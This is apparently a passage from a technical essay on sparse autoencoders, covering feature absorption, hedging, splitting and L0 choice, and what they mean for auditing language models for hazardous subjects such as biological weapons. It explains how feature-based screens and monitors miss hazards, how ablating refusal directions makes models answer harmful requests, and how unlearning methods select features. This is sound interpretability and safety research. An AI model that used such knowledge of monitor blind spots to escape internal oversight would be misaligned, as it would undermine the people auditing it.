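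The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model answers. Changing the activation at the word's position then has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not a feature there has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in these later layers, but an ablation can't confirm it.

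They suggest replacing the ablation with the share of the probe direction that each feature supplies. If feature i has activation fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, its share is

fᵢ(dᵢ·h) / (x·h)

and the feature counts as absorbing if this exceeds a chosen threshold. The shares of several features can be added together, and the main features can be allowed a small share of their own. SAEBench, a later set of standard tests for SAEs, adopted a version of this, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes. It works in every layer and needs no prompt that makes the model name the concept. This would be a considerable advantage for hazardous subjects, where a model may refuse to answer. The cost is that the share shows only what is in the activation, and no longer whether the model uses it.

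### Absorption across dictionaries and models

Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of public ones. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in dictionaries with about 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and more common at low L0. Both trends fit the mechanism, since a larger dictionary has room for more single-word features that can take over a letter, and absorption reduces the number of active features, which matters more at low L0. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters, so a low rate for one parent concept is weak evidence of a low rate for another in the same dictionary.

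Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on both models and TopK SAEs on Llama. All of these SAEs showed absorption, so it is not limited to Gemma or to the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope. The L1 SAEs all used the same penalty coefficient and had L0 values of 25 to 50 for Qwen2 and 27 to 110 for Llama. They are too few and too similar to show how absorption depends on dictionary size or sparsity in those models.

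Gaps in a general feature would also matter to an auditor trying to suppress a concept. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B gave for a word by zeroing the feature for the correct letter and activating the feature for another. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, the edits changed the answer substantially on average, but they worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. They also worked less well with larger dictionaries. Absorption is one possible explanation for the failures, since zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, but Chanin and colleagues did not measure how many it caused.

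Using a smaller dictionary, as the trend with dictionary size suggests an auditor should, leads to a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with only one feature on a parent and a child, with the child present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The feature represented mostly the parent, but it also included some of the child's direction, about a quarter as much. This lowers the reconstruction error, because the feature then partly reconstructs the child when the child is present. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent hedging, since the child never occurs without the parent and so never causes the feature to fire on additional texts.

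Hedging requires only that concepts be correlated, not that they form a hierarchy. To measure it in Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers took SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, added 64 new features to each and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose what the new features now represent, so their decoder directions should shift along the new ones. The shift was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer. It shrank as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. A small dictionary may therefore give an auditor a hazard feature with fewer gaps, but one whose direction also includes parts of other subjects that tend to occur with the hazard.

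### Partial absorption and looser hierarchies

In the toy model every concept had a fixed strength, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent concept's strength vary a little, the parent feature no longer turned off completely in every case. The table shows how the two features responded to sample inputs.

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent feature | Child feature |
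|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is called partial absorption. The child feature always adds the parent and child directions in the same ratio, so it cannot follow changes in the parent's strength. Here it supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent feature makes up the difference. When the parent's strength falls below 0.78, the parent feature has nothing to add, and it can't subtract the excess because feature activations can't be negative.

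Partial absorption is easy to overlook if one checks only whether a feature fires. In the second row of the table, the parent is fully present, but its feature responds at less than a quarter of its usual strength. A monitor that raised an alarm at half the usual strength would miss every case that included the child.

Chanin and colleagues also relaxed the hierarchy, so that the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. Absorption weakened but did not disappear. When both concepts were present, the parent feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1. The child feature still included about a third of the parent direction, and it added this to the reconstruction even when the parent was absent. The outcome depends on the L1 penalty. In a similar set-up, quadrupling the L1 coefficient stops the parent feature from firing whenever both concepts occur together.

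Hazardous subjects are more like this last case than like spelling. A text can discuss a pathogen without any connection to weapons, so the hierarchy is loose. The toy result suggests that a feature for the pathogen could still absorb part of the hazard direction if the two often appear together in the model's training text. The general feature would then respond too weakly to some hazardous texts, and a measure based on the hazard direction would respond to some harmless ones.

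### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption makes a feature's encoder and decoder point in different directions. In the four-concept model, complete absorption gives a cosine of 0.71 between them, for both the parent and the child feature. One possible remedy is therefore to tie the weights, so that the encoder and decoder use the same direction. In the toy model, the tied SAE recovers all the concepts' directions. It also does so with ten concepts in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, although the reconstruction is then no longer exact.

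Tying the encoder and decoder weights helps in an SAE with a ReLU or JumpReLU because a tied feature that points along the parent direction p receives the input p·x. If the child direction is perpendicular to p, this input is the same whether or not the child is present, so the feature fires in both cases or in neither. To fire only when the child is absent, the feature would need a negative child component in its encoder. Tying would put the same component into the decoder and make the reconstruction of the parent less accurate.

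The argument fails for TopK SAEs, where a feature can also be inactive because others have larger activations. For example, an SAE with K = 1 could have two tied features of length 1, one along p and one along p + c. When only the parent is present, their inputs are 1 and 0.71, so the first fires and reconstructs p. When both concepts are present, the inputs are 1 and 1.41, so the second fires and reconstructs p + c. The reconstruction is exact and absorption is complete, despite the tied weights. With K = 2, both features would fire and add too much of the parent, so separate features would be better.

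Even with a ReLU, tied weights do not always favour the parent's own direction. Two tied features along p + c and p − c also exactly rebuild the parent's text, both with and without the child. Their L1 penalty is lower than that of separate features if the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's occurrences. In the toy model it is present in only 20%, so the experiment could not have revealed this. This solution is less harmful than absorption because the p + c feature fires whenever the parent is present and has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's direction.

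Tying the encoder to the decoder also does not prevent hedging, because hedging changes both in the same way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the loss for every mixture of parent and child in a tied SAE with a single feature, and the minimum was always a mixture.

In real dictionaries, the encoder and decoder directions differ considerably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between them in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers, and lower values still in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Absorption doesn't account for all of this difference. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary had the least similar encoders and decoders. The encoder has to point away from the neighbours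 to avoid responding to them, just as the "cat" detector must not respond to "happy". Tied weights also prevent this adjustment.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained tied SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Tying reduced the number of features that never fire but made reconstruction worse. They did not measure absorption, so it remains open whether tying removes it in a language model.

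Their own method uses a milder constraint, which improves the reconstruction. It requires the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, but otherwise lets the directions differ. The features in Chanin and colleagues' proof already satisfy this for every δ, since (p − δc)·p = 1 and c·(c + δp) = 1, so the constraint permits complete absorption.

### When L0 is wrong

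An L0 that is too low can distort a dictionary even if there are enough features for every concept and no hierarchy among them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show this with five concepts, each present in 40% of activations, so two are present on average. The first concept tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with five features and an L0 of 2 learned all the concepts correctly. Another SAE, started from the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent in the presence of the others, those features took on a negative amount of its direction.

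Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a form of hedging, caused by too few active features instead of too small a dictionary. In a larger toy model with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average, but the SAE had an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. They prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Comparing two sparse dictionaries by reconstruction error can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

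Too high an L0 also mixes concepts, but in the toy model it left many features intact, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. The damage from too low an L0 was also hard to undo. An SAE that began training at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while one that began at 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many features contain parts of the same concepts. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between tokens. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks also performed best around that value.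 By this standard, many public SAEs are too sparse. The SAE with the "short" feature, for example, had an L0 of 59.

An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. In some layers the average cosine is nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely. 200 is also higher than the L0 values of 25 to 100 at which first-letter features scored best in Gemma Scope. Those scores were for single features, whereas the sparse probes could combine several (16 in one experiment). An auditor who wants one reliable hazard feature may therefore need a different L0 from one who plans to combine many.

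A higher L0 might also reduce absorption itself, at least in TopK SAEs. Chanin and colleagues tested absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE with 12 concepts, of which 2.14 were present on average, and set K to 2. That was slightly too few for separate features but enough with absorption, which needed only 1.9 active features on average. With K = 3, separate and absorbed features would both reconstruct the activations exactly. If the parent was sometimes weak, separate features would do better, because an absorbing child feature would add too much of the parent. An L1 penalty of any strength, by contrast, favours absorption, so weakening it reduces the pressure without removing it.

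## Why each fragment aligns only weakly with the hazard direction

Splitting and absorption both produce fragments of the general concept, which are narrow features whose decoders contain the general direction along with more specific content. A fragment with a larger specific component has a smaller cosine with the general direction, even if it contains all of that direction.

### The angle between a fragment and its parent

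Let p be the parent concept's direction, with length 1, and assume for now that the auditor's hazard direction h is exactly p. A child concept adds specific content along another direction r, also of length 1 and perpendicular to p. If the specific part is α times as long as the general part, the child feature's decoder points along

d = p + αr

The inner product of d with p is 1, and the length of d is √(1 + α²), so the alignment is

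cos(d, p) = 1 / √(1 + α²)

| α | Alignment | Screen with a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | flags the feature |
| 3 | 0.32 | flags the feature |
| 4 | 0.24 | misses it |
| 8 | 0.12 | misses it |

The cut-off is at α ≈ 3.2. Any decoder with a positive component along p can be rescaled to fit the formula, with r as the direction of the remainder, so α is another way to state the angle. How large α is in real dictionaries remains an open question.

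In Chanin and colleagues' proof, complete absorption gives α = 1, and the screen would easily flag the child feature. But the absorbing features they found in Gemma 2 2B mostly had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, which correspond to α between about 7 and 20. If all the parts of a decoder were perpendicular and equally strong, it would take 11 other parts to bring the alignment below 0.3, and nearly 70 to bring it down to the 0.12 of the "short" feature. More likely, a few specific parts are much stronger than the general one. A word's identity probably takes up far more of an activation than its first letter does.

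The average activations of whole concepts have a much smaller α. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that a child concept such as "bird" keeps the component of its parent, "animal", and adds a refinement perpendicular to it, which is the geometry of p + αr. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared average activations for parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The difference between child and parent was almost perpendicular to the parent, and the cosine between child and parent averaged 0.72, so α was about 0.96. A screen would flag a feature with such a direction. α may be smaller for these averages because averaging over many inputs removes much of what is peculiar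 to each one, whereas a feature for a single word can include all of it.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that orthogonality results of this kind are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Similarly, if a parent's average were the mean of its children's averages, arithmetic alone would make the child-parent differences roughly perpendicular to the parent on average. Both points weaken the case that the pattern reveals how a model uses a hierarchy, but neither affects the alignment formula, which needs only the angle.

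*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) shows that the hierarchical pattern is approximate and arises because words with related meanings tend to occur near each other. The pattern also appears in word2vec, a much simpler method that builds word vectors from these statistics alone. A fragment's component along the hazard direction could therefore reflect shared vocabulary. For spelling, the ablation of "short" ruled this out by showing that the model used the component. A hazardous subject would need its own test.

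### Weak alignment with full effect

To see how much a fragment contributes, write the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e:

x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec + e

Taking the inner product of both sides with h gives

x·h = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ·h) + b_dec·h + e·h

The left side measures how strongly the activation expresses the hazard. If the decoder columns have length 1, each feature contributes its activation times its alignment. The screen uses only the alignment.

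Suppose a text has the activation p + 8r, and one feature with that direction reconstructs it. The feature fires at √(1 + 8²) ≈ 8.06 and has an alignment of 0.124 with p, so it contributes 8.06 × 0.124 ≈ 1 along p. This is the same contribution as that of a perfectly aligned parent feature firing at strength 1. It stays the same for every coefficient α of r, because the activation grows by the same factor as the alignment shrinks. The "short" feature comes close to this pattern.

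A probe that measures x·h directly would therefore respond just as strongly to this text as to one that contains only the parent. But an auditor who relies on the list of flagged features and sets all of them to zero would leave the hazard direction fully present in this activation.

Weak alignment can also mean a weak effect, as in partial absorption. If a child feature has absorbed a tenth of the parent direction, its decoder points along c + 0.1p, where c is the child's own direction. Its alignment is 0.10, and it contributes 0.1 to x·h when both concepts are present at strength 1. Alignment alone is not enough to distinguish this feature from one with α = 10 that supplies the whole parent.

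The other two terms matter less for choosing features, though the error can contain part of the hazard direction. The bias is the same for every text, so it can't separate hazardous texts from harmless ones. At α = 8, p accounts for only 1/65 of the activation's squared length, or 1.5%. A feature that pointed along r alone would reconstruct almost all of the activation, so training only weakly rewards including p. The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Qwen2 0.5B explained 77% to 83% of the variance, leaving about a fifth to the error. An error of that size could easily contain the entire hazard direction. No feature would then supply it, so even scoring many features together would not find it.

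### What a lower threshold costs

An auditor could lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.05, which would catch fragments with α up to 20. One drawback is that unrelated features would start to pass by chance. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the cosines between random directions in a high-dimensional space are approximately normally distributed around zero. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation of these cosines is 0.02.

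The screen compares every feature with the hazard direction, so the largest cosine that arises by chance is much higher than the typical one. Among 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine with a fixed hazard direction is usually about 0.08. Cai and colleagues also derive a law for extreme angles, but it applies to the closest pair among all the directions. With 16,384 directions, that pair has a cosine of about 0.12, which would be the wrong baseline for a screen with one hazard direction. The normal approximation gives the following expected numbers of false alarms.

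| Threshold | Largest α caught | False alarms among 16,384 random directions | Among 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 134 | 8,600 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 1,900 | 121,000 |

By this standard, a threshold of 0.1 seems to produce almost no false alarms. An auditor could read 134 false alarms at a threshold of 0.05, but could hardly read 8,600.

Real decoder directions reflect the structure of the model's activations, which usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so they are not random. If, for example, the decoder directions and the hazard direction all lay in a 500-dimensional part of the space, the typical cosine would be 0.045, the largest of 16,384 would be about 0.18, and about 200 unrelated features would exceed 0.1. The random baseline can therefore underestimate how strongly unrelated features align with h. An auditor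 can get a more realistic baseline by comparing the same dictionary with directions for harmless subjects, computed in the same way as h.

A harmless feature could have the same α as a feature for a hazardous special case, and then no threshold would separate them. For example, a feature for the treaty that bans biological weapons contains the general subject and a lot of specific content about diplomacy. The alignment measures how much of a feature's direction belongs to the general subject, but not whether the specific part is dangerous.

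### An empty result and a reassuring one

Splitting and absorption can produce fragments with identical directions, but the auditor sees different results. Suppose every fragment has α = 8 and the threshold is 0.3.

| | After full splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest alignment in the dictionary | 0.12 | about 1 |
| Features flagged | none | the general feature |
| Hazardous texts without a flagged feature | all | those where a fragment has taken over |

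After full splitting, an auditor can at least detect the failure. If a probe along h separates hazardous texts from harmless ones but no feature aligns with h, the auditor knows that the model represents the subject and that the dictionary has no single feature for it. The screen can still find features after splitting. In the pet example, both combined features have α = 1, so the screen would flag each at 0.71.

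*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating features as independent can break one coherent concept into several weakly aligned features. The researchers added a training penalty that encourages each decoder direction to give similar weights to neurons that tend to be active together. They then used the features to steer Llama 3 8B towards refusing harmful requests. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts was larger than with an ordinary SAE in the same set-up, by 20.1 percentage points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench. Less fragmentation would explain the improvement, but the features may also be better for steering for some other reason.

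After absorption, an auditor who found one feature clearly aligned with a hazardous subject, as in the first-letter experiments, would have good reason to stop looking, even though the screen had missed the absorbing features. Chanin and colleagues warn that such a feature gives a false sense of understanding.

Decomposing x·h can reveal the gap. When a fragment fires on a text in place of the flagged feature, x·h is high but the flagged feature contributes little or nothing to it. The auditor needs such a text to see this, and the decoder directions alone do not provide one.

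### Errors in the hazard direction

So far h has been equal to p, but in practice the auditor estimates h from labelled texts. The choice of texts can affect the fragments' alignment with h more than the parent feature's.

Suppose that the hazardous texts cover k narrow subjects equally, each with the activation p + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are perpendicular to one another. Suppose also that the average of the harmless texts contains none of these directions. The difference of means is then

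p + (α/k)(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

The specific parts shrink as k grows, but they don't disappear. With α = 8, the alignments with the estimated direction are as follows.

| Subjects in the labelled texts | Parent feature | Fragment for an included subject | Fragment for an omitted subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With ten subjects, a screen at 0.3 would catch all ten fragments, which it would have missed with the true parent direction. But a fragment for any other subject would have an alignment of only 0.05, which is within the range of chance. The screen would therefore find mainly the special cases the auditor had already thought of.

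Collecting more texts of the same kind would not solve this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, using 32 refused and 32 answered prompts for each. Directions from different random draws within a category typically had a cosine of at least 0.95, but those for different categories typically had cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. A direction from their large pool of prompts had an average cosine of 0.70 with one from a separate benchmark. If h had a cosine of 0.70 with p and the rest of h were unrelated to the features, the parent feature would still have a cosine of 0.70 with h, but the cosine for a fragment with α = 8 would fall from 0.12 to 0.09, close to the largest value expected by chance.

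These numbers are only a rough guide, because refusing a request is different from representing a hazardous subject. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of just 0.16 between the directions for harmful requests and refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

The closest evidence on harmful subjects comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions*, in which Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, including weapons, on Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weight vectors. This suggests that one hazard direction could serve for many subjects. But the training set had only ten prompts for each kind of harm and ten safe prompts, so the common direction may partly represent how those safe prompts differ from everything else.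 The probes' accuracy fell from about 0.9 on held-out prompts to between 0.60 and 0.65 on other datasets. The words that scored highest on the weapons probe in one layer included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" as well as "terrorism". After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, newly trained probes were also highly accurate, so the first direction did not contain all the information.

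### Behaviours with several directions

A concept may also have no single direction for the auditor to estimate. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues tested this for refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

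They then looked for cones of such directions. They optimised several perpendicular directions at once, so that any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights, meaning any direction in the cone, would also control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to several directions. Two perpendicular directions can affect each other, because later layers combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction from the activations, a direction perpendicular to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions such that removing any one leaves the activations' cosine with the others unchanged in every layer, and they found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more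 of these directions together made the model answer more of the harmful requests, and removing at least four worked better than removing the usual difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal in these models depends on more than one mechanism. They acknowledge that they may have missed other directions, because they optimised every direction towards the same target responses.

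Other results favour a single direction, at least for controlling behaviour. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that directions for refusing harmful requests are highly consistent across tasks, and that removing one general direction cut the refusal rate on such requests from 68% to 20%. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and benign requests in nearly the same way, and the categories shared a core of SAE features. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because different directions can have the same effect on behaviour. But a screen measures angles, so it can miss a feature that lies along a different direction from h, even if both directions make the model refuse.

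If a hazardous subject also had several directions, an auditor could measure how much of each decoder direction lies in the space they span. With five perpendicular directions h₁ to h₅ and a decoder column of length 1, the score would be

√((d·h₁)² + (d·h₂)² + … + (d·h₅)²)

A fragment with α = 8 that contained any one of the five would score at least 0.12. But random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically score 0.05 instead of 0.02, so the fragment would be harder to distinguish from a random direction.

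## What dictionaries show about biological and other hazards

Most of the evidence on splitting and absorption comes from letters, cities and other harmless subjects, for which labels are easy to get. Several research groups have searched dictionaries for features on hazardous subjects, mainly biological ones, and usually find many features for each subject. Splitting and absorption would both produce this result, but it would also occur if the model represents the subject as several separate concepts, in which case it isn't a defect in the dictionary.

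### Which hazards get their own features

Templeton and colleagues ran an early large search on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. Their three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, all covered the model's middle layer, and each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. On ordinary subjects, larger dictionaries both split existing features and added new ones, two effects that Bussmann and Leask later measured in GPT-2. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

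Templeton and colleagues found safety-relevant features that included ones for insecure code, deception, scam emails and biological weapons. An appendix lists many more, with short descriptions, most of them written by Claude. It includes one feature about biological weapons from the smallest dictionary, and about eight from the largest on biological weapons or engineered viruses. This resembles the San Francisco case but is weak evidence of splitting, because the researchers chose the features by hand and do not report whether the eight fire on the same texts as the one. At least three of the eight descriptions concern biological weapons in general, so the largest dictionary may still have a general feature. The descriptions are also imprecise. The main text describes one feature as being about developing biological weapons, while the appendix describes the same feature as being about discussion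 of the threat they pose.

Templeton and colleagues checked four harmless features and found that the texts on which each fires strongly match its description. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires on texts that match its description, and left this to later work. A general feature with gaps from absorption would fail only this second test.

Some concepts had no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To find out why, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They gave each name to the model and checked whether any of the five most active features specifically represented it. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1/N, where N is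 the number of features that ever fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion of them to have an even chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

A concept can be present in the reconstruction even if it has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A rare hazardous subject might likewise appear in a dictionary only as a combination of broader features.

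Dictionaries also contain features for hazards in general. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the start of Claude's refusal fires on drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A screen for one hazard might flag such a feature, but the feature would not distinguish that hazard from the others.

### Classifying harmful prompts with many features

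In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, another Anthropic study from 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether features help to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague presents at a lab meeting. They trained one logistic regression on the SAE's feature activations and another on the model's raw activations, using synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They then tested both on several other synthetic datasets and one they call "human". They ran the comparison on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of about a million features.

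A prompt has many tokens, so the classifier needs one number to summarise each feature's activations. Bricken and colleagues tried the activation on the last token and the highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). With max-pooling, the features outperformed the raw activations on every synthetic dataset. On the human dataset, the last token worked better, and for Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations slightly outperformed the features. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does, which may have led the classifier to overfit the synthetic data. But there is a good reason to use max-pooling for a hazard spread over narrow features, because a narrow feature may fire on only a few words in the middle of a prompt.

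Adding extra biology text to the SAE's training data also improved the feature classifier on every dataset except the human one. This fits both Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule and the recovery principle, since the extra text makes hazardous concepts more frequent relative to everything else. An auditor can add such text without retraining the language model. However, the experiment measured classification, so we can't tell from it whether the extra text produced a general feature or just more narrow ones.

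The classifier using dictionary features most clearly outperformed the one using raw activations on prompts that Bricken and colleagues had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. With a dictionary trained on 90% biology text, the features had a ROC AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts. ROC AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The features also revealed that both classifiers had learned to treat an irrelevant cue in the training prompts as a sign of harmlessness.

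Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which are easier to read than a regression on thousands of features. The trees were less accurate than the regressions, but trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations. A simplified tree used only three features, one that fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens and two that fire on narrower practical topics. Its thresholds were close to zero, so its classification depended almost entirely on which features fired. The tree could combine features for more specific topics, so it did not need a feature for "harmful request about biological weapons".

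Their most puzzling result is that a classifier trained only on the SAE's residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out, did about as well as the other two. Adding the residual to the features also closed the gap wherever the features had done worse than the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest that the L1 penalty could be responsible, because it makes an SAE underestimate the strength of active features. If the SAE recovered every feature at 90% of its true strength, the residual would be a copy of the whole activation at 10% strength, and a linear classifier could compensate with larger weights.

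The dictionary may also lack features for part of the hazard, which would leave that part in the residual. One could test this by rescaling the active features to fit the activation as closely as possible, then training a new classifier on what is left. If that classifier still worked well, shrinkage alone would not explain the result. Whatever the explanation, Bricken and colleagues regard raw activations as a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most.

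### Selecting features by how often they fire

Researchers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model must choose which features to suppress, and they usually do so without a hazard direction. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) compares how often each feature fires on texts related to biological weapons and on Wikipedia articles. The method discards features that fire too often on Wikipedia, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and keeps those that fire most often on the hazardous texts. In one case study, suppressing a single biology feature removed some knowledge.

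Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, developed this approach further, using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used abstracts of expert-level virology papers as hazardous texts and general biology abstracts as harmless ones. In each layer, they took the k features with the largest difference between the two sets in the number of tokens that activated them, then kept those whose total activation was at least three times higher on the virology texts. They fine-tuned the model to stop these features from firing on virology while keeping its activations on general biology the same. The best settings used up to 10 features in each of 13 layers for Llama, and up to 30 in each of six layers for Gemma.

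WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 25%. The models' accuracy on it fell close to that level, while their other knowledge was largely unaffected.

| Accuracy on | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 68.3% | 30.9% | 55.3% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary biology | 76.8% | 74.1% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
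| General knowledge | 61.2% | 60.3% | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The selected features may not have contained all the hazardous knowledge. The training loss also penalises the average activation of all features on the virology texts, so the fine-tuning may have suppressed features outside the selected set. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain in distributed form. Their selection rule also favours features that fire often, so a feature that had absorbed the hazard direction for one rare subtopic would probably not be among the top k.

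Labels for the selected features can be misleading. Ashuach and colleagues list the ten most prominent features in layer 14 of Gemma, with labels from the public catalogue Neuronpedia. An auditor who relied on these labels would have discarded half of the list. One label describes flowers and another financial crises, but they found that the "flower" feature also fires on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. They suggest that the features mix several themes or that the labels are too narrow. Three more features have labels with no evident link to biology: economic inequality, ongoing processes and technical codes. They do not discuss these three, and the selection rule may simply have picked up irrelevant features.

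### Why the number of features is a poor guide

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, built a catalogue of 1,758 safety-related features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The catalogue covers pornography, politics, violence and terror, but not biology. To find the features, they used 10,000 pairs of queries. Each pair had a query containing a sensitive concept and a version of it that a language model had rewritten to remove the concept. A feature qualified if at least about 75% of the queries it fired on contained the concept, and if it fired on at least about 20% of the queries containing the concept.

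Weng and colleagues set the second threshold low because they expected most features to represent a narrow part of a subject. The filter therefore keeps narrow features as well as general ones, and a long list of narrow features does not mean general ones are missing. The filter also excludes features that fire on less than a fifth of the relevant queries, which could include absorbing features.

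Weng and colleagues trained several TopK SAEs, each with 20,480 features, on the same layer and found that the number of safety-related features also varied greatly with sparsity.

| Features active per token (K) | Safety-related features |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The model and its knowledge were the same in every row, so the number of features doesn't measure how many parts a hazardous concept has. Weng and colleagues think the count falls at high K because hazardous subjects take up a small part of the activation space and a less sparse dictionary assigns fewer features to them. The filter may also lower the count, because at K = 2,000 about a tenth of the dictionary is active on each token, so few features would fire on only one query of a pair.

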